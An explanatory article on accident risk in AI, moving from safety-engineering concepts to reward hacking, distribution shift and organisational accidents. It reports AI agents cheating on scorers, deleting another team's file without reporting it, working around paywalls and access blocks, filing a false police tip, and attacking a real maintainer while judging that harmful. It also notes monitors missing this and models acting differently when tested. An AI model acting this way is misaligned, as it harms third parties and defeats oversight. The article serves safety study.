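# Accident risk in advanced AI: what it would take to design systems that do not cause accidents

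## What counts as an accident, and what "safe" means in engineering

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system. The usual example is a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Other examples are a doctor prescribing the wrong dose of a drug on the advice of medical software, and a power cut caused when an AI model running an electricity grid overloads a line. Engineers have dealt with unintended harm from machines since the boiler explosions of the nineteenth century, and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from safety engineering, the discipline that grew out of that work. AI researchers adopted the word "accident" in the 2010s and still disagree about how much it should cover.

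### Accident, hazard, near miss, risk

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses a camera and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Suppose such a car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The broken leg is the harm, and the collision is the accident, meaning an event that causes harm which the people who built and used the system did not intend. Safety engineers also count losses other than injuries. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, includes property damage, pollution and mission failure, and tells design teams to agree at the outset on which losses matter. One team planning a probe to an icy moon listed the possibility that microbes from Earth would travel with the craft and that scientists on a later mission would mistake them for native life.

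A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions around it, leads to an accident. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes firmly (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 18 metres to stop. The hazard is the car heading for a person who is closer than that. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on things outside the car, such as whether the person jumps clear. If she does, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not.

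A hazard, for design purposes, is a state that the system never needs to be in and that its designers can do something about. Leveson objects that if anything that could lead to harm were a hazard, every aeroplane in the air would qualify, and the designers of an air traffic control system cannot keep the planes on the ground. They use a narrower hazard, two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. "A moving car" is useless as a hazard for the same reason. Hazards therefore also depend on where designers draw the boundary of the system. The engineers of a braking system cannot decide where people cross the road, but a city's planners can, so a busy crossing on a fast road is a hazard for the planners.

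Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers often multiply the two. But according to *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building software with machine learning, rough grades such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to tackle first. The braking system has at least two hazards to rank. It may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind. Making the software quicker to brake lowers the risk to the pedestrian but raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

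### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification (the statement of what it must and must not do) for a given time or number of uses. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of accidents, and it is a property of the whole system in its setting. People often confuse the two. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we would not say that the brakes failed, because they worked as specified.

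NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though all its parts worked. When the landing legs unfolded during descent, the movement set off spurious signals, which engineers expected and which were not a fault in the legs. Other engineers had told the programmers that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines and the craft fell onto Mars. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the requirements were wrong, so making either part more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

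Suppose a small delivery robot travels along pavements, and its camera cuts out ten times a day. Each time, the robot stops until the picture returns. These stops delay deliveries but hurt nobody. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because its failures lead to a safe state. This approach works only if a safe state exists. A car that stopped in the fast lane whenever its camera flickered would be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

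Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. *Safety* borrows this example from Leveson and adds that a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerous can make even a thin-walled tank safe. The chapter applies the same reasoning to AI: better training data, or a model that copes better with blurred images, means fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can do as much damage as before. It recommends treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and working on what happens when the model errs. A model's accuracy is a measure of its reliability, though people often cite it as evidence of safety.

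### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is right for the system's real use. The lander's software met its requirements, so it would have passed verification. Only validation could have caught the missing requirement, which was roughly that the software should not count signals from the unfolding legs as a landing.

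Suppose the specification requires the braking system to stop the car for any pedestrian on a marked crossing, in daylight, at speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour. Engineers can verify that the system meets this specification by driving the car at dummies on a test track. Validation means checking whether the specification is adequate for real streets, where a car that passes every track test can still hit someone who is crossing at night, stepping out between parked cars or pushing a bicycle.

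Machine learning makes even verification difficult. Nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera precisely enough to check a neural network against the description, which is much of the reason developers train the network on examples. Engineers can prove that a conventional program does exactly what its specification requires, but *Safety* notes that a wrong assumption about the surroundings or a missing requirement can still lead to an accident.

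### Remove the hazard, then control it, then limit the damage

Safety engineers remove a hazard if they can, control it if they cannot, and limit the damage in case control fails. The US military has long included such an order of preference in its system safety standard. An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, ranks design for minimum risk first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Under the later edition, MIL-STD-882E, the goal is still to eliminate the hazard. Where that is impossible, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, engineers reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, considering the most effective measures first. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* states that the same process now covers hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

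A city that closes a street to traffic removes the hazard that cars pose to pedestrians. Automatic braking controls the hazard, and a bonnet that gives way under a pedestrian's head limits the damage. Warning beeps and driving lessons rank lower because they depend on a person doing the right thing within about a second.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy (spare copies of a component) and add-on protection systems among the least effective and most costly safety measures. Automatic braking is an add-on, so it would rank low too. The paper cites the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. It recommends instead that designers replace dangerous materials with harmless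 ones, cut needless complexity and loosen the links between parts. On these grounds it argues against the sociologist Charles Perrow's thesis that some systems make accidents inevitable.

Limiting damage comes last in the order, but it requires less foresight, which matters for systems nobody fully understands. As Dulac and colleagues put it, a shipbuilder does not have to predict every way a ship could sink in order to provide lifeboats.

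### What "accident-free" can mean

Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents. Most industrial standards define it less strictly. *ISO 26262*, which covers electronics in road vehicles, defines it as freedom from "unreasonable" risk, and *IEC 61508*, a more general standard, as freedom from "unacceptable" risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) observes that both definitions allow some risk. An industry white paper on automated driving, excerpted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ties "unreasonable" to society's moral concepts in a given context. Its objective appears to be a "positive risk balance", which includes fewer crashes on average than a human driver has.

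This modesty has practical grounds. A car is certain to hit nobody only if it never moves, but people need cars for travel. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* warns that if a law demands absolute safety, developers who must balance safety against mobility face legal uncertainty, and at worst the technology never reaches the road. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear bombs. The surest way to prevent an accidental detonation is not to build the bomb, and most of the other effective protections also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

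Suppose a braking system causes only one death per billion kilometres on average. A fleet of cars with that system that drives ten billion kilometres a year will average ten deaths a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of a year with no deaths is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Anything that people use widely enough will have accidents unless the risk per use is zero. SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, also acknowledges that some accidents come from combinations of hazards that each looked too improbable to matter.

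"Accident-free" can still be an achievable design goal if it means that no known hazard remains uncontrolled. Leveson gives a policy of this kind, similar to NASA's, which requires the design to eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure a person. Where a hazard remains, the designers must document their analysis and trade-offs and ask the customer to accept the result. A team can meet these requirements and show that it has, but it may still have missed some hazards, because no method of hazard analysis guarantees a complete list.

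Alternatively, "accident-free" can mean that the risk is below a stated level, such as one death per billion kilometres. This definition includes hazards that nobody thought of, because every death counts equally, whatever its cause. But somebody has to choose the level and measure whether the system meets it, and the rarer accidents are, the harder that is to measure.

### How AI researchers took up the word

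People had talked of "AI accidents" before 2016, but the term became common mainly through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. Public debate at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but Amodei and colleagues thought the problem could be discussed productively without such scenarios. Their running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They sort accidents by whether the designer chose the wrong objective, checked it too rarely because frequent checks were impractical, or went wrong in how the system learned, and they derive five research problems from these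 categories.

Amodei and colleagues look for the causes of accidents in the model's objective and training, which is a narrower search than a safety engineer would make. Leveson would also examine the operators, the managers and the machinery around the model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases, paying particular attention to what the existing categories leave out.

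By 2019 it was common to divide the risks of AI into accidents and misuse, meaning harm that people use AI to cause on purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident means having a more careful or competent engineer. Both remedies change the behaviour of a single agent, and in many situations, they wrote, that would barely reduce the risk. They called this remaining risk structural risk. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading of the war's origins, the railways helped cause it, though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks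 from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a funder's account of its interest in the field, similarly lists misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects.

The most useful case in Zwetsloot and Dafoe is an early 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigations then showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

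### The dispute over "accident"

The Uber crash was an accident in Leveson's sense, because nobody at Uber wanted a pedestrian to die. Several writers on AI would hesitate to call it one, and they have two separate reasons for wanting a narrower term.

Some researchers separate accidents from harm that an AI system causes knowingly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "mistakes" for what others call accidents. An AI agent makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. If the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, the paper calls this misalignment. The paper separates the two because they need different defences. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes, but a misaligned system is an adversary, so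 the paper borrows from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because the paper's notion of knowing is very broad, as Shah and colleagues concede. It covers a model acting on a bias it has learned as a sort of instinct, and a model that training has led to believe a harmful action is good.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also exclude misalignment, and they exclude carelessness as well. In their definition an accident happens even though the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. Companies that know of a danger and sell the product anyway come under a separate heading, "indifference", with Ford and the exploding fuel tank of its Pinto as an example. The Uber crash would probably belong there. Yet Grey and Segerie list inadequate testing among the causes of accidents, which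 is difficult to square with reasonable practice. Their own AI example shows how blurred the edge is. While OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. Was it reasonable to leave the run unwatched? (If the text harmed nobody, this was strictly a near miss.)

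| Definition | The AI knowingly acts against its developers' intent | The developers were careless |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson: accident | Counts, as any unplanned loss does | Counts |
| Amodei and colleagues: accident | Counts | Counts |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: accident | Counts | Counts, often with structural causes as well |
| Shah and colleagues: mistake | Does not count (misalignment) | Counts if the AI did not know |
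| Grey and Segerie: accident | Does not count (misalignment) | Does not count if they knew the danger (indifference) |

The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the word "accident" more harshly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. He thinks most of that risk is structural, like climate change, and he expects reckless and negligent deployment by default. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the people who "should have known better". He thought "misuse" was wrong too, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are willing to trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later added that he objected less to the words than to treating them as the only two options.

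Many of the replies in the comments were about how people use the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, said that calling a product failure an "accident" invites blame: people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes could not see how "accident" absolved anyone. A driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes through a shop front has had an accident but is still to blame, and the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep some word that distinguishes unintended catastrophes from intended ones, because newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have intended an AI catastrophe.

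Rob Bensinger argued that if the field spoke of "recklessness risk" instead of "accident risk", researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else, and attention would shift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its makers. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but said the framing still leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also said that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes agreed that "accident" and "misuse" are a poor pair of categories for existential risk. For example, neither word fits a war in which two countries use AI systems that do as their generals ask and the fighting kills everyone.

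Krueger's critics seem to be right about how engineers use the word "accident". Aviation and nuclear investigators use it all the time and still go on to find fault. Krueger is also right that an explanation which stops at the engineer's error misses why the error was likely, and the Uber crash supports this. The two points are compatible as long as "accident" describes only what happened and leaves blame and causes open.

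From here on, "accident" therefore has the broad sense of an event that causes harm which the people who built and used the system did not intend. This includes harm from negligence, and also harm from an AI that knowingly acts against its developers' intent, because no person intended that harm either. It excludes deliberate misuse and purely structural harm in which every system does what its users want, although competitive pressure can still be a cause of accidents. The broad sense matches engineering practice and is easier to apply when something goes wrong. An investigator can establish that a car hit someone, or that an agent wiped a database, well before anyone can establish what the model "knew" or whether its developers had been reasonable. A definition that depended on those answers would leave the hardest cases out of the record.

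Shah and colleagues worry that the broad sense of "accident" covers both a model that errs and a model that works against its overseers, when a defence against one may do little against the other. For example, testing can reveal that a braking system misreads shadows, because it will misread them on the test track too, but it may miss a fault in an AI system that can tell when it is on the track and behaves differently on the road.

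## How AI models come to do harmful things nobody intended

Developers train a machine-learned model to behave as they want, instead of writing its behaviour line by line as they would for a conventional program. They write a training program that runs the model on huge numbers of examples or practice tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished model does whatever scored well in training, which is usually close to what the developers wanted. When it isn't, the model can do harm even if the training program has no bugs.

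### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five of their research problems with the cleaning robot. Ten years later, researchers have solved none of them completely.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | Still live in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase that is in its way | Yes. AI agents delete files that other people need |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera | Yes. Cheating rates vary from under 1% to over 60% between models |
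| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask its owner about every object before throwing it away | Yes. Agents take more steps than people have time to check |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in a socket | Yes, but in a new form. Language models do most of their trial and error in closed practice environments, so the danger is a gap in the enclosure |
| Distribution shift | It uses office cleaning methods on a factory floor | Yes. No training set covers everything a model will meet |

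### When the score is not the goal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Developers want to reward useful work, but a computer cannot measure usefulness directly, so they reward something it can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. NIST, the US standards institute, describes "reward hacking" as the problem of models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

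*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

To see how training could favour that choice, suppose the reward is one point for each gigabyte freed, and losing the file does as much harm as freeing 30 gigabytes does good.

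| Action | Reward | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's own expired files | 2 | 2 |
| Also ask the other teams what they can spare | 4 | 4 |
| Delete the other team's file | 9.1 | 9.1 − 30 = −20.9 |

The harmful action has the highest reward. A developer who had only watched the agent choose between the two harmless actions would still think the reward was a good one, because it exactly matches the real value of both.

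More capable agents are more likely to find harmful actions that score well. Suppose one in every hundred possible actions is harmful but scores higher than any honest action. An agent that tries ten actions at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of these. An agent that tries a thousand is almost certain to (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%). A reward that worked well for a weak agent can therefore fail for a strong one.

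Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For each model, Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios. It keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

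OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are rough. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

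The spread in cheating rates is still far too wide to be noise, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5. But even the best rate, 0.8%, is not negligible. If it carried over to everyday work, an agent would cheat about eight times in every thousand tasks.

Measured rates of cheating can also be too low, because they include only the cheating that is noticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read the actions and reasoning of agents in its own tests. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

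Closing a loophole, as in ordinary debugging, may not prevent further harm. A rule against deleting other teams' files would fix the build cache problem, but it rules out only the action with the highest reward, and the action with the next-highest reward may be harmful too. MIRI, a research institute in California, describes a real example in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried other commands to get round the block.

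Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. Without any instruction about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, often because the model had looked up a published solution. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the study's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. Four models cheated more after a warning, though this may be partly chance, since the 1,518 runs allowed only one attempt per model, challenge and set of instructions.

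Catching AI agents' cheating does not reliably stop it, at least when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was a teammate's work to copy. In other experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat labeled as having failed review. Most of them copied it, though a human programmer would probably have taken the label as a warning.

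### Situations unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and the situations in which it is used. In an unfamiliar situation, a model may give a wrong answer with more confidence than usual, whereas a person often notices that the situation is unfamiliar.

Suppose a hospital trains an alarm to detect infections from body temperature alone. The patients in its records had temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, and nearly all the feverish ones had an infection. Training arrives at this formula for the probability of infection at temperature T:

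p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(T − 38.5)))

At 38.5 °C the formula gives a 50% probability of infection, and at 40 °C it gives 98.9%. Suppose a patient then arrives with heatstroke and a temperature of 42 °C. The formula gives 99.997%, but he has no infection, and the records contained nobody like him. The probability depends only on how far the temperature is above or below 38.5 °C, the border between "infected" and "not infected", and not on how many similar patients the hospital had seen. Neural networks do far more complicated calculations, but many turn the result into a probability in much the same way, so they can also give very high probabilities for inputs unlike anything in their training data.

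The best-known medical case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which makes medical-records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

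Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model caught 843 of them, or 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors would have had about seven false alarms for each true one. Wong and colleagues also found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time in Michigan. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and random scoring would give 50%.

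Distribution shift is probably not the whole explanation. Epic had used a different definition of when sepsis begins, one that depended on when doctors started to act, so the two sets of figures partly measure different things. Epic also objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a clearer case of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), by some of the same researchers, compared the weeks before and after the first Covid patients arrived. Patient numbers fell by 35% because the hospitals had put off routine operations, yet sepsis alerts rose by 43%, and Michigan switched its alerts off. The hospitals had been using the same model on a different mix of patients.

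Epic overhauled the model in 2022. In October of that year, the health news site STAT reported that the company had changed the input data and the definition of sepsis onset, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients should make the training data more like the patients on the ward, but it cannot prepare the model for a new disease that emerges later.

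A programmer who debugged the temperature alarm would find that it calculated the formula correctly. Testing it on old records held out of training would not reveal the problem either, because those records include no heatstroke patients. The hospital can add heatstroke to the training data once somebody has thought of it or a patient has had it.

### Working around an obstacle

AI agents often meet obstacles, such as a website that requires a password or a tool that rejects a request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude sometimes responded. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that normally required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government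 agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so this was closer to a near miss than an accident, but a detective could have wasted days on it. It took two months for the tip to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

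Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean programmers' forum PyTorchKR. When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks included web searches, data collection and filling in forms, and were unrelated to hacking. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of the cases, but it accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked their security and monitoring.

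Training probably encourages persistence. Suppose a model earns one point for finishing a task and nothing for reporting honestly that it could not. Any workaround with some chance of success then has a higher expected score than stopping. If the developers subtract five points whenever they catch a forbidden workaround, but catch only one in twenty, the expected penalty is 0.25 points. A workaround that succeeds more than a quarter of the time still scores better on average than stopping.

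Removing persistence is difficult because people want agents to have it. An agent that finds a dead link should look for another copy of the document, but one that finds a paywall should stop and ask. In both cases the agent has requested a page and not received it. Working around the paywall is wrong because of who owns the page and what they permit, which may not be clear from the error message. Training the agent to give up at every obstacle would make it safer but not very useful. Switching off internet access removes the hazard from Anthropic's own tests, but many customers want agents because they can use the web.

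### Knowing and acting anyway

In the Philadelphia case, the model may not have understood what it was doing. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 is harder to explain that way. The institute was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had left the internet connection on, as it normally did, and had some safety filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number for its model Claude Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs.

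In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. This suggested the innocent explanation that Mythos 5 had not realized it was acting in the real world.

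*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident. During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some trials, they then let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet connection produced realistic responses to its actions. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the test.

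After about four additions, the information led Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it did so anyway in 3 of 25 trials.

This rules out missing information as the explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because nobody had told it that the maintainer was real, telling it so should have lowered the attack rate. The model could also identify the attack as wrong, since it did so when asked. Anthropic saw something similar when it investigated separate incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic edited a record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

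It is less clear what the model "believed" while attacking. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its arguments were bad. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They think this is evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

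The replay was a simulation, so if a model suspected this, its behaviour might be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay for this reason. The doubt is smaller for Mythos 5 because the original attack was real.

Six of the seven models in the replay, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Shah and colleagues would probably call this misalignment rather than a mistake, but that classification depends on their broad notion of "knowing". Saying that something is harmful when asked may not involve the same processes as taking the harm into account halfway through a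 difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over well to direct questions and badly to long tasks, though they could not check this without details of the training.

This makes the fault unusually hard for a developer to find. The obvious way to check whether a model understands a rule is to ask it, and here the model would answer correctly. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also miss the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning seemed to justify its actions.

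### No faulty line to find

After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, engineers could identify the missing requirement, and a few lines of code would have fixed it. OpenAI's researchers could likewise correct the flipped sign that made GPT-2 offensive. In the cases of the build cache, the sepsis alarm, the false tip and the attack on the maintainer, there was no faulty line of code to correct. The software ran each model correctly, and the harmful behaviour came from the model's weights. A large model has billions of weights, most of which contribute to many different behaviours, so nobody can stop it from deleting other people's files by reading through the weights and removing the one responsible.

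Developers change a model's behaviour indirectly, by retraining it, giving it different instructions or limiting what it can reach. They then test it again to see whether the harmful behaviour has become rarer, but if it has, they may not be able to tell why. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay experiment and appeared to do much better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected it was being tested.

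## Accidents that arise from the whole system and the organisation

Some accidents, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, happen even though every part works as specified. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have disagreed about whether people can prevent such accidents or whether some systems will have them however well they are run. The dispute began with nuclear plants and spacecraft, but it now concerns AI companies too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, about two months after the first warning signs.

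### Normal accidents

In 1979, more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, four things had gone wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the situation worse. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

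The operators got much of the blame. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. For example, some chemical plants use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in either stage can turn up in the other. Tight coupling means that there is no slack. Each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, and operators cannot pause the process or use a substitute. A system can have one property without the other:

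| | Interactions are easy to foresee | Interactions are hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a lecturer falls ill, a university can find a substitute or postpone the lecture, so surprises do little damage. When a dam fails, there is no time to recover, but engineers understand how dams fail. Perrow expected unpreventable accidents only in systems where failures are both hard to foresee and too fast to recover from.

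Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people build or run is perfect. Designers add alarms, buffers and spare parts to deal with the failures they foresee, but they cannot foresee every combination of failures. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 41 billion sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all. When a harmful one occurs in a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before the operators understand what is happening. Extra safeguards add parts, and therefore more combinations. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the design, even if they are very rare.

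In Perrow's view, good management cannot solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. A tightly coupled system needs central control, since only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for debate. But when a system is complex, the people on the spot need to make the decisions, since only they can make sense of small, odd failures. Doing both is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow recalls concluding that if such a system could also cause a catastrophe, "perhaps it should not exist".

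Perrow classes few accidents as "normal accidents". He excludes the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He thinks the great majority of accidents are preventable component failures, and that pressure to keep up production makes them more common.

A clean safety record can be partly luck. The leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each time some other condition for a catastrophe was missing, such as wind blowing in a dangerous direction or a crowd nearby.

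### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits these organisations are supposed to share, including putting safety first, constant training, backups, and a culture of watching for trouble. The high-reliability researchers also thought organisations could escape Perrow's dilemma if leaders set goals and training centrally and then trusted people on the spot to make decisions.

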